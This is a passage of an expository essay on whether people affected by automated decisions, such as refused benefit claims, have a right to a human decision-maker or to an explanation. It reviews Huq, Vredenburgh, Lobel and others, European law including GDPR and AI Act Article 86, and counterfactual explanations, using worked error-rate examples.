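If the law excludes programs from benefit decisions, the claimant gets a human officer whether she wants one or not, and so do the thousands of people whom the program would have paid quickly. A French law of 1978 excluded programs in this way by barring courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) proposes such a right as a safeguard for fair trials. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, partly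 in the name of human dignity. Those bans protect people from a practice but do not entitle them to have a human do the same job.

Any form of the right needs a way to tell human decisions from automated ones. The legal scholar Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), points out that people choose a program's data, its goal and its settings, so in a sense every automated decision involves human judgment. He concludes that the right makes sense only as a demand either for human judgment after the program has classified the person or for a decision made without the program. Even an officer who decides without the score may use software to add up the claimant's wages. The ICML paper predicts that decision-makers that combine humans and AI will blur the line further.

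### The argument from accuracy

One argument for the right is that people are entitled to the most accurate decision an institution can reasonably provide, that humans decide more accurately than programs, and that people are therefore entitled to a human decision.

Huq rejects the second premise. He considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have good records, such as those on welfare, bail and parole. He argues that programs usually make fewer errors than people in these decisions. If so, the entitlement to accuracy would be a reason to use the program. Huq also doubts that anyone is entitled to a correct result in their own case. American constitutional law requires procedures that keep the overall risk of error acceptably low, and even a criminal court may convict someone without being certain of their guilt.

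Individual stories make the right look more attractive than the averages do. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. A conscientious person looked into the result and found the error, but a right to a human decision would not guarantee everyone such a careful reviewer. Huq cites two studies of probation officers whose overrides made risk assessments less accurate, and most of the bail judges who overruled their program also did worse than the program would have.

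The accuracy argument is stronger where a person can find information the program lacks, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. But a program that could read the claimant's receipt and correct the entry would satisfy her claim to accuracy as well as an officer could.

### Dignity and being treated as an object

Many supporters of the right think it would survive even if programs were more accurate. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity that humans should keep the final say, or at least review decisions, in areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. The underlying argument might go like this:

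1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as an object.
2. A program that decides alone treats her as an object, because it responds only to data about her.
3. A human decision-maker can respond to her as a person.
4. So she is entitled to a human decision, at least when a lot is at stake.

Germany's Constitutional Court relied on something like the first premise in 2006, when it overturned a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The law treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. But humans would have given the order to fire, so a human decision-maker is no guarantee against this wrong.

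The second premise attributes to the program a fault that depends on the agency. An agency that uses a program can still tell the claimant which facts counted against her, correct any that are wrong and apologize, while one that employs a human officer can have the officer sign forty refusals a day without reading them. Hurried officers working from paper files can also replace human beings with their "data shadows", a complaint that Shany records about automated decisions.

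Huq disputes the third premise. He argues that going before an official can be humiliating, especially for people on welfare, who already face stigma. A powerful stranger examines the claimant's failings and may dislike her. A decision by a program, which can't dislike her, might be easier to bear. Huq gives the example of people who find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He also complains that writers use "dignity" too loosely, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions.

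These objections show that a human decision does not always protect dignity better, though it may sometimes. One claimant may prefer to disclose an illness on a form, while another may feel insulted that nobody would listen to her. If what protects dignity depends on the person, then dignity supports letting people choose between an officer and a program, but gives little support to a rule that forces an officer on everyone.

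A related complaint is that programs judge people by what others like them have done. Huq thinks this complaint has some merit, although taken literally it would rule out most human judgment too, since an officer who believes a claimant's story also relies on experience with other claimants. Huq explains the merit with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on those odds that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past, and the screen looks blue to her. If it later turns out to have been another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight. Unlike the owner's odds, what the friend saw depended on the colour of the screen at that moment.

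Huq accepts that this difference matters when a government blames people for what they did. If it penalizes claimants for fraud because people with similar records often commit fraud, an honest claimant can be penalized as easily as a dishonest one, and the penalty does not deter dishonesty. He thinks the point has limited scope because most government programs make predictions, and general evidence is often good enough for those.

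The benefits agency's program fits neither description. The agency uses it to estimate whether a claimant's income is below the limit, not to accuse anyone, and could usually check the actual income. The claimant can reasonably object to a refusal based on a 46 per cent chance when a telephone call would settle it. But her complaint is about the agency's evidence, and the agency could resolve it by adding a question about the $900 to the program.

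### Being heard, and being judged by an equal

Another argument holds that people should be able to put their case to whoever decides it, and that only a human can listen. Huq doubts that the law gives much weight to taking part for its own sake, as distinct from taking part to change the result. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing each of them. American defendants may represent themselves in criminal trials, but he reads that right as protecting their choice of representative. He suspects that the wish for a human listener, apart from any effect on the outcome, is little more than an aesthetic preference that later generations may not share.

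That is too dismissive of someone who is about to lose her income. A person can care about having her say even when she expects to lose, and the surveys of job seekers suggest that many do. The claim that only humans can listen is now the weaker part of the argument. Suttle and Lillis found that language models respond to legal arguments, though also to things that should not matter. In experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, a hearing also made algorithmic judges seem fairer. Anyone who thinks these hearings are worthless has to explain what a human adds besides the ability to respond.

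Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an answer. They expect arguments about human accuracy to wear thin as technology improves, so they look for a reason to keep human judgment that does not depend on results. Their reason is equality between citizens:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that the two sides could in principle change places.
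2. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a program could not.
3. So a program should not take the juror's place, however accurate it is.

They call this condition role-reversibility. A juror who knows that she could have been the defendant judges in the spirit of "there but for the grace of god", and her verdict is a way for citizens to govern themselves. On this view, the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it also has robot defendants.

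Unlike the argument from accuracy, this argument would still hold if a more accurate program were found. Its weak point is the meaning of "could" in the claim that two people could change places. If a bare possibility is enough, almost any human judge qualifies, including a rich one who will never face eviction. If the judge must run a real risk of ending up on the other side, many human judges fail the test. A benefits officer might lose her job and have to claim benefits herself, but a jury of citizens fits the ideal much better than a salaried official.

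A critic can also argue that if role-reversibility is meant to stop one group from imposing burdens that it will never bear, there may be other ways to achieve that. Legislators could approve the program's rules and live under them, and the program could decide former officials' claims in the same way as everyone else's. Supporters of role-reversibility would then have to explain what was still missing. Huq accepts that the constitutional right to a jury probably prevents a machine from deciding guilt, but he does not think this settles the moral question. He is also not persuaded that a state's legitimacy depends on each person's direct involvement in its decisions.

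Mercy is one possible basis for a right to a human decision. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that judges who could change places with the people they judge are better able to show mercy. They also argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that it cannot be automated, even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right because it is discretionary, so nobody can demand it.

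No defendant is entitled to mercy, but a legal system might still have a duty to keep someone who can show it. That would be a reason to give certain officials discretion, which a legislature could do without granting each person affected a right to a human decision. A program could reduce the sentences of defendants who show remorse, but this would not be enough if mercy means acting from compassion.

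### An emerging human right

Shany thinks the right to a human decision is becoming a human right under international law. That status would make it universal and impossible to forfeit, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as governments. He argues that new human rights usually gain recognition through moral arguments, an analysis of the problem they address, and broad political support.

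The moral arguments he collects include concerns about arbitrariness, discrimination, lack of accountability and the loss of any chance to take part. As evidence of growing acceptance, he points to laws on several continents. The French law of 1978 influenced the European rules that followed. A Chinese law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation and reject decisions made solely by automated means if these significantly affect them. An African Union convention containing a version of the right came into force in June 2023, after 15 states had adopted it. Since he wrote, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum for data protection authorities, has produced a resolution on human oversight of automated decisions that lists regulators from France, Hong Kong, South Korea and Switzerland, among others.

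These texts differ more than the list suggests. Shany himself notes that some ban certain automated decisions, while others let people opt out or provide an appeal. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty, protects a person from solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A state might satisfy that wording by letting the claimant submit her account to the program. Three countries could therefore all recognize "the right", yet the claimant could have an officer from the start in one, an officer on request in another and only a text box in the third.

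Wide adoption also doesn't show that the right is justified. Huq found little record of why European lawmakers included it in their 1995 data protection rules, and little sign that those rules had any practical effect. The GDPR has had more effect, including on Uber. Shany's argument is best read as a forecast of what states will recognize, and in his later paper he is more cautious about how quickly they will act. He reports few, if any, effective efforts to adapt international human rights law to AI, and recommends starting with standards that are not legally binding.

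### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", wherever a machine is suited to the task. Such a decision comes from a program that does not rely on flawed training data, performs to the usual standards of its industry, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He offers the idea tentatively and leaves much of the detail to later work.

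Statisticians use "calibrated" in a narrower sense. A program is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of 1,000 claimants who score 0.4, about 400 should qualify. If 600 of them do, their scores are too low, and an agency with a threshold of 0.5 is refusing people who are more likely than not to qualify.

Scores that are right overall can still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that 200 of those 1,000 claimants are seasonal workers, of whom 120 qualify, and that 280 of the other 800 qualify. The total is 400, as the score of 0.4 implies. But the seasonal workers have a 60 per cent chance of qualifying, so the agency would have paid them if the program had scored them correctly. An officer who sees one claim at a time would probably miss this pattern, so the example supports Huq's view that a flaw in the system calls for a better system more than for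 a human in each case.

Statistical calibration alone would be a poor standard. About 6,100 of the benefits agency's 10,000 claimants qualify, so a program that gave every claimant a score of 0.61 would be perfectly calibrated. It would also pay all of them, including the 3,900 who do not qualify.

Calibrated scores can also produce very unequal errors. Take two groups of 1,000 claimants in which everyone scores either 0.9 or 0.2, and suppose the scores are accurate in both groups:

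| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0.9, so the agency pays | 800 | 300 |
| Score 0.2, so the agency refuses | 200 | 700 |
| Claimants who qualify | 760 | 410 |
| Wrongful refusals | 40 | 140 |
| Wrongful refusals as a share of those who qualify | 5% | 34% |

A score of 0.2 means the same thing in both groups, yet qualified people in group B are more than six times as likely to be refused. Huq acknowledges that common measures of equal error conflict, and argues that returning to human decisions would not remove the conflict. He is right, but the conflict leaves his own proposal incomplete, because a court could not enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision until someone decided which kind of equality it requires.

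The right would also do little for the claimant with the car. Huq says the most important question about someone like Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. If the benefits program meets his standard, the mistake about the claimant is one of the errors that even a good system makes. His proposal protects claimants as a group, and he is also sceptical of individual appeals to a human, so she would need some other way to correct the record.

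Huq would keep programs out of decisions that involve moral judgment and decisions for which nobody has a sound measure of success, such as some evaluations of teachers. He was writing in 2020 about programs that learn to predict a measured outcome. Language models can now produce arguments for both sides of a moral question, so the problem is less that a program can't answer one than that nobody may have authorized it to.

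The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. It also suggests that the public, which now prefers humans to make government decisions, may eventually call for AI to make them.

### A right to automation

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that where AI outperforms people, the law should recognize a right to demand AI and a duty to use it, and should sometimes prohibit humans from intervening. In her view, lawmakers judge AI by its failures without asking how often people fail at the same job. She wants them to compare humans and machines on six things: performance, the number of people they can serve, opacity, how easily others can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

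Aviation already has the kind of rule Lobel favours. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Pilots train for these flights but hand control to the autopilot where the margin is smallest. Lobel also supports clearing eligible people's criminal records automatically, so that they don't have to apply.

Refusing a benefit is quite different from both examples because the claimant and the agency may disagree about the right result, and the agency saves money if she loses. Everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, and the passengers and the airline want to avoid one. Automatic record-clearing gives people something they are owed, so few of them will want a human to reconsider. Scotland already allows automation of this sort.

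Some of Lobel's other evidence supports a more modest conclusion. She cites a study by Amit Haim which found that algorithmic tools made child-welfare caseworkers better at their jobs. That is a reason to give caseworkers the tools, but it does not show that the tools should decide without them.

Comparing humans with machines can also mislead when the two will work together. A year before Lobel's essay, Crootof and colleagues criticized policymakers for what they call the "MABA-MABA" approach, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that a system combining the two has its own problems, which the law must address separately. Their criticism applies equally to lawmakers who add a person to fix a program's weaknesses and to an agency that removes one because the program scored better by itself. The agency should compare the whole process with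 and without the officer, including what happens to people who complain.

An essay in the magazine Noema defends a right to freedom from automation, on the ground that automated systems can erode people's ability to make decisions for themselves. It accepts that automation can improve services such as renewing a driving licence. The essay's argument applies better to someone choosing her own medical treatment than to a benefits claimant, who never had the power to decide her own claim. It might still support letting the claimant choose who decides it.

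Requiring a human decision can also restrain a government by making its actions more expensive. Michigan's investigators, for example, would have struggled to make as many fraud findings as the program made by itself. Huq accepts that such friction can be valuable, for instance if it limits the use of armed drones. But he doubts that an individual right is a good way to provide it, because people who invoke their rights one at a time seldom shift the balance of power between themselves and the state. A cap on accusations, or a rule that an agency must budget for investigating each one, would restrain the government more directly.

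Lobel's claim need not conflict with a right to a human decision if people can choose. Shany thinks they may have good reason to insist on AI that is better than human, and that existing rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress could support such demands. A claimant could then ask for the program if she wants to be paid quickly, or for an officer if she distrusts the program. The two claims conflict when an agency can afford only one option, or when the law imposes the same one on everybody. If agencies had a duty to automate, someone else would also need to judge whether the program is better, as Michigan's experience suggests.

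### When the officer is worse than the program

The right to a human decision is hardest to defend when that decision would be less accurate and more biased than the automated one. Suppose 5,000 native-born people and 1,000 people born abroad qualify for a benefit. The program wrongly refuses 4 per cent of each group. Officers working without it wrongly refuse 8 per cent of the native-born claimants and 16 per cent of those born abroad.

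The program would wrongly refuse 240 people, 40 of them born abroad. If the law excluded the program, the officers would wrongly refuse 560, 160 of them born abroad. So 320 more people would go without money they were owed, and people born abroad, who most need protection from officials, would fare worst.

Letting claimants opt out does less damage. If one claimant in ten from each group asks for an officer, wrongful refusals rise by 32. The added risk falls only on people who chose an officer, and some of them may think the choice is worth it. But few claimants know how often officers make mistakes. Claimants could also exploit the officers' bias. Native-born claimants with doubtful claims might ask for an officer because they expect sympathy, while claimants born abroad would be wise to stay with the program.

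Review has a more mixed result. Suppose everyone whom the program refuses gets a review, and officers may only change refusals into awards. They correct half of the wrongful refusals of native-born claimants and a quarter of those of claimants born abroad. Wrongful refusals fall from 240 to 130, and both groups are better off than under the program alone. But the program wrongly refused both groups at the same rate, whereas after review 2 per cent of native-born claimants who qualify remain without the benefit, compared with 3 per cent of those born abroad. The officers may also overturn correct refusals. If they overturn 5 per cent of 3,800 correct refusals, they add 190 wrongful awards. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful award should accept these extra awards, and could reduce the gap between the groups by hiding the claimant's place of birth from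 the reviewer.

Huq's main real-world example is federal sentencing in the United States. Judges had to follow guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion can make decisions less consistent, but weaker evidence that the sentences became less accurate, since guidelines can be consistently too harsh and there is no agreed measure of a correct sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and found it so fragmented that it is difficult to tell what is known.

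Success was easier to measure in Flint, Michigan, where the city had a highly effective program for predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The program didn't judge anyone's character or conduct, so arguments from mercy or role-reversal hardly applied to it. The change harmed residents whose defective pipes were not found.

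The argument from role-reversal does not depend on results, so someone who accepts it could still prefer the officers in the benefits example. She would have to tell the 320 additional people that equality between citizens matters more than their rent, and tell those born abroad that equality requires a judge who is biased against them. That position is hard to defend for a benefit with a published income limit, but it is at least arguable for a criminal verdict, where citizens may disagree about what deserves blame. If the benefits agency offers a choice, it could print the error rates of the officers and the program on the claim form, with separate figures for people born abroad.

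## The right to an explanation

A person whose benefits claim is refused might be entitled to know why, even if she has no say in whether an officer or a program decides it. A right to an explanation would require the benefits agency to tell her what led to the refusal, what justified it, or both. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation, and European lawyers argued for years over whether a regulation had already created a legal one.

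### Speaking for oneself

Much of the philosophical debate responds to an argument by Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. A limit counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument runs as follows:

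1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent themselves to institutions and adapt to their rules.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

Informed self-advocacy involves being able to influence what the rules are, to plan one's life so as to meet them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in institutions where some people have authority over others who cannot realistically opt out. Welfare agencies fit this description, and so can companies that control access to credit or work. She points out that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rule they broke.

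Vredenburgh's example of the threat is IMPACT, a program Washington, D.C. adopted in 2009 to find poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of their scores and could find nobody to explain how the scores were produced. She says her argument also applies to paper bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque, as in Kafka's *The Trial*.

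One objection is that explanations aren't necessary because evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realized that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer because of her credit score can't easily object until she learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

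### Rules, causes and someone to call

Vredenburgh distinguishes intentional explanations, which give the decision-maker's motives, from causal explanations and from normative ones, which are justifications. She thinks institutions owe people normative and causal explanations that refer to the relevant rules.

A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in a particular case. People need such explanations to influence the rules as well as to challenge decisions. In 2017, America's telecommunications regulator asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without giving any reasons, few people could have offered a useful answer.

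A causal explanation helps people plan. A lender might tell applicants which financial habits generally lead people to repay, and which of those habits improve an applicant's chances under its rule. This information is about borrowers in general, unlike an explanation of what would have changed the program's output for one applicant.

In Vredenburgh's view, decision-makers seldom have to disclose their motives. A single rejection rarely reveals discrimination, so American regulators compare hiring rates. If an employer hires members of a protected group at 80 per cent or less of the rate for the group with the highest rate, that counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer may have to justify its hiring procedure.

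Explanations tailored to each person would be useful but could cost too much, while general ones are cheap but may be too crude to use. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give a high-level description of their rules and provide free experts to help people use that description. When Indiana tried automating decisions about welfare eligibility, people received refusals that cited a "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker to ask which signature was missing, but a state senator complained that they now had nobody to call.

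How much a high-level description helps depends on what it includes. The claimant with the car already knows that she earns $600, so she learns nothing useful from hearing that the income limit is $1,200. If the agency told her that it counts every payment into a bank account as wages, she could work out what had happened to the $900 without the agency having to open her file. Similarly, publicity about how Australia's Robodebt program averaged incomes helped people correct their debts.

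For a program that learned its own rule, however, a simple description may be only roughly true. Vredenburgh thinks the acceptable amount of simplification depends on the situation. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet the rules. In competitions for jobs and similar opportunities, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as all the competitors are equally well placed to understand what is required. Where little is at stake, she thinks the right does not apply. It is difficult to decide which cases those are, because each of Behm's rejections may have been minor, but together they kept him out of work.

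### Trust and understanding

Other philosophers base the right on different interests. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start with consent. A company that collects people's data usually asks their permission first. But if its program keeps learning, the company can't say in advance everything it will do with the data. Kim and Routledge argue that people can give meaningful consent only if they have grounds to trust the company with uses it cannot yet describe, and that the company gives them such grounds by being ready to explain itself later.

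They derive two rights from this. Someone the company has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation, which helps her identify what needs correcting and who is responsible. They also regard an explanation as part of any genuine apology. In 2019, for example, a man who applied for an Apple Card received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. When the couple complained, a representative blamed the algorithm.

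The other right is to an updating explanation, which people can request even if nothing has gone wrong, to decide whether to keep trusting the company. Kim and Routledge compare this to a hospital that removes tissue during an operation and later wants to use it for research. The patient should have a chance to refuse.

This account also covers targeted advertising and other uses of data that do not deny anyone anything. It fits the benefits agency less well. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, and a welfare agency typically acts under a statute, whether or not the claimant trusts the agency.

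In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham base claims to information on two kinds of agency. Practical agency is the ability to act effectively on one's values. A person has a claim to information about a system if the system restricts this ability and seriously affects her life, and the information would help her correct or reduce the effects. Her claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge something she is responsible for, such as a crime. Cognitive agency is the ability to understand important facts about one's own life and decide what to think of them, even if one can't change them.

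Their main example is Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in 2015 that left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. She wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager screened him with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. He had never been convicted of a crime. The manager refused to let him move in, and his mother could not contest the accusation because she did not know what it was.

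Arroyo learned the reason for the refusal too late to do anything meaningful about it. Rubel and colleagues think she still had a claim to know, because she was entitled to judge for herself how others had treated her family. She needed little technical detail to do so, mainly that an automated system had run the check without taking her son's condition into account. Vredenburgh's argument supports such a claim less directly, since it focuses on what people can do with an explanation.

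However, the interest in understanding one's life is so broad that it could support demands for almost any information. Rubel and colleagues respond that other considerations can outweigh these claims, and that the claims weaken when the stakes are low or the information is hard to provide. This is sensible, but a company could still claim that every explanation is too expensive.

They also think the Wisconsin courts satisfied Eric Loomis's claim to understand his prison sentence, because the trial judge gave independent reasons for it. This holds only if those reasons, not the COMPAS score, led to the sentence.

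### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on "public reason", and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want.

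The claimant's case shows how a right to an explanation of a specific decision could be unnecessary. If the agency sent her its records and she saw "$900, wages", she could correct the entry without anyone explaining the decision. A right to see and correct her data, together with an appeal, might be all she needs. Supporters of a right to explanation can reply that records may contain hundreds of entries, and that she needs to know which ones affected the decision.

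Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. One difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which cases these are. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 300 of the 4,000 claimants it turns down. If auditors rechecked 400 refusals at random, they would find about 30 errors. If everyone refused got a usable explanation, and a third of those wrongly refused noticed the mistake, the claimants would find 100.

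That comparison doesn't show what the explanations add. If 80 of the 100 would have found the mistake just by reading their records, explanations account for only 20. The agency could measure the difference by sending records alone to half of the people it refuses, and records with an explanation to the other half. If the people who receive explanations find few additional errors, that would strengthen the case that explanations are unnecessary.

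Public reason is the idea that people who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A rule that a program learned from data may have no such justification. For example, the data might show that people who apply late at night are less likely to qualify, but that pattern is not a reason to treat them differently. Officials could still justify their choice to use the program. Vredenburgh also sets a lower standard than public reason does. She asks only for the rule and some account of why it is appropriate, and not every citizen has to find that account acceptable.

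People may want an explanation of a whole system mainly to tell whether it is fair, and an audit might show this more reliably. Lazar's argument does not establish an individual right to such an explanation either, because he defends a duty that officials owe mainly to the political community.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and natural science policy. For instance, a government may set a speed limit using a statistical model that few drivers could understand. This objection has less force against Vredenburgh, who applies her argument to every opaque institution that people cannot avoid. She can also distinguish the speed limit from such automated decisions, because drivers know the limit and can obey it without understanding the model.

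In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that institutions can give people the explanations they want. It may be impossible to tell which factors affected a complex program's decision. Even when it is possible, people often want to know the reason a factor counted, and a program has no reasons of its own. She compares asking a program for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Organizations do have reasons for using a program, but she notes that they often keep those reasons secret, and that disclosing them would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

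Secrecy seems a weak objection to a right that is meant to overcome secrecy. An agency that can say why it chose a program and what it told the developers to optimize can give people some of the reasons they want. The claimant also cannot learn from outcomes what happened to her $900. Taylor herself leaves open how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) raise a newer objection about accuracy. They argue that an explanation helps people speak for themselves only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). But in some decisions the criteria for a good choice have to be discovered along the way, and they argue that demanding such explanations in these cases conflicts with accuracy, whether a human or an AI system decides.

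A publisher's editor who chooses first novels can't list in advance everything that makes one good. If she had to give each rejected author reasons an outsider could verify, she might rely more on things like length and the author's previous sales, and miss an unusual book she would otherwise have recognized. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. They think people are still owed detailed explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

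The objection hardly affects the claimant, because a statute sets the income limit. It matters more for a child-welfare hotline, where workers have to judge which facts suggest danger. Vredenburgh could accept a complex program making the decisions if a simpler rule were used to explain them. But if the simpler rule matches the program in only 90 of 100 cases, ten people may get a false explanation without knowing it.

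A better reply is that explanations can help people correct errors, which can make up for accuracy lost by using an explainable program. Suppose an opaque program gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and nobody can identify the mistakes. An explainable program gets 600 wrong, but the explanations allow people to find and correct a quarter of them, leaving 450. This works only if people can recognize errors and the institution corrects them. A rejected novelist, for example, might be unable to show that the editor was wrong even with a full explanation.

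### What European law grants

The European legal dispute concerned the GDPR, which requires organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. According to Kim and Routledge, the three distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a single decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. They concluded that the GDPR required only a general explanation beforehand. The regulation's preamble does mention an explanation of the decision reached, but a preamble is not binding.

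Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a program always gives the same output for the same data, someone with a complete account of how it works could work out any decision, even before it is made, though in practice few applicants could do the calculation.

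The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it invoked trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she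 may see.

The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's. But it concerns how a company used someone's data, and does not require the company to defend its rule. The duty it interprets also applies to solely automated decisions, so it would generally not cover the refusal of a claim if an officer was meaningfully involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. People can ask for an explanation if an organization relied on the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers many systems used for benefits, credit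 and hiring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. In practice, Article 86 starts on the same date, because it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which the Omnibus also postponed. Someone might still argue that the article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

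Under Article 86, an agency could not avoid explaining a refusal by having an officer sign it. It might still try to give a very limited explanation, for instance by naming the program and stating that the claimant's income was too high. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article with the same title as Vredenburgh's, describes Article 86 as innovative but weak on enforcement and accountability.

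### The smallest change that would have helped

The Court's suggestion that a company could describe the effect of different data resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. It states the smallest change that would have altered the result. Suppose the benefits agency's program uses a simple rule:

score = 0.70 − 0.02 × *I* + 0.02 × *A*

Here *I* is the claimant's recorded monthly income in hundreds of dollars, and *A* is the number of years she has lived at her current address. The agency pays if the score is at least 0.5. The claimant's recorded income is $1,500, which is her $600 in wages plus the $900 from the car, and she has lived at her address for three years. Her score is therefore 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.46, which is 0.04 too low.

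| Change to her data | New score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.46 | Refused |
| Recorded income of $1,300 | 0.50 | Paid |
| Five years at her address | 0.50 | Paid |
| Recorded income of $1,400 and four years at her address | 0.50 | Paid |
| Recorded income of $600, without the car money | 0.64 | Paid |

Because $200 and two years have no common unit, someone has to decide how to compare them to find the smallest change, and might also exclude changes that the claimant cannot make. Pamuk argues that this choice gives the people who design and run the system power over those who depend on it.

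Rubel and colleagues point out that counterfactual explanations are easy to understand and fairly easy to compute, and that a company can provide them without revealing how its program works. If Carmen Arroyo had learned that a single criminal charge was the reason for the refusal, and that her son would have been accepted without it, she would at least have known what to dispute.

But a correct counterfactual can still be bad advice. Suppose the agency tells the claimant only that it would have paid her if her income had been $200 lower. She might cut her working hours and lose $200 a month because of the agency's mistake. If the agency also tells her that it recorded her income as $1,500, she can see that the figure is wrong.

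The risks are greater when people have little choice but to follow the advice. Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that lists what parents must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents could influence the result, but the state would gain control over their private lives, and they could not question whether the changes made sense. Each family that complied would also reinforce the patterns the program relied on, making the program harder to reform.

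A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is justified. Every row in the table would be correct even if the agency had no good reason to count years at an address. The agency might count them because people who have moved recently are more likely to have out-of-date records. Or the program might have learned that people who move often tend to be seasonal workers, whose earnings in a busy month make them look ineligible. The claimant could reasonably accept the first reason and object to the second, but she would get the same counterfactual either way.

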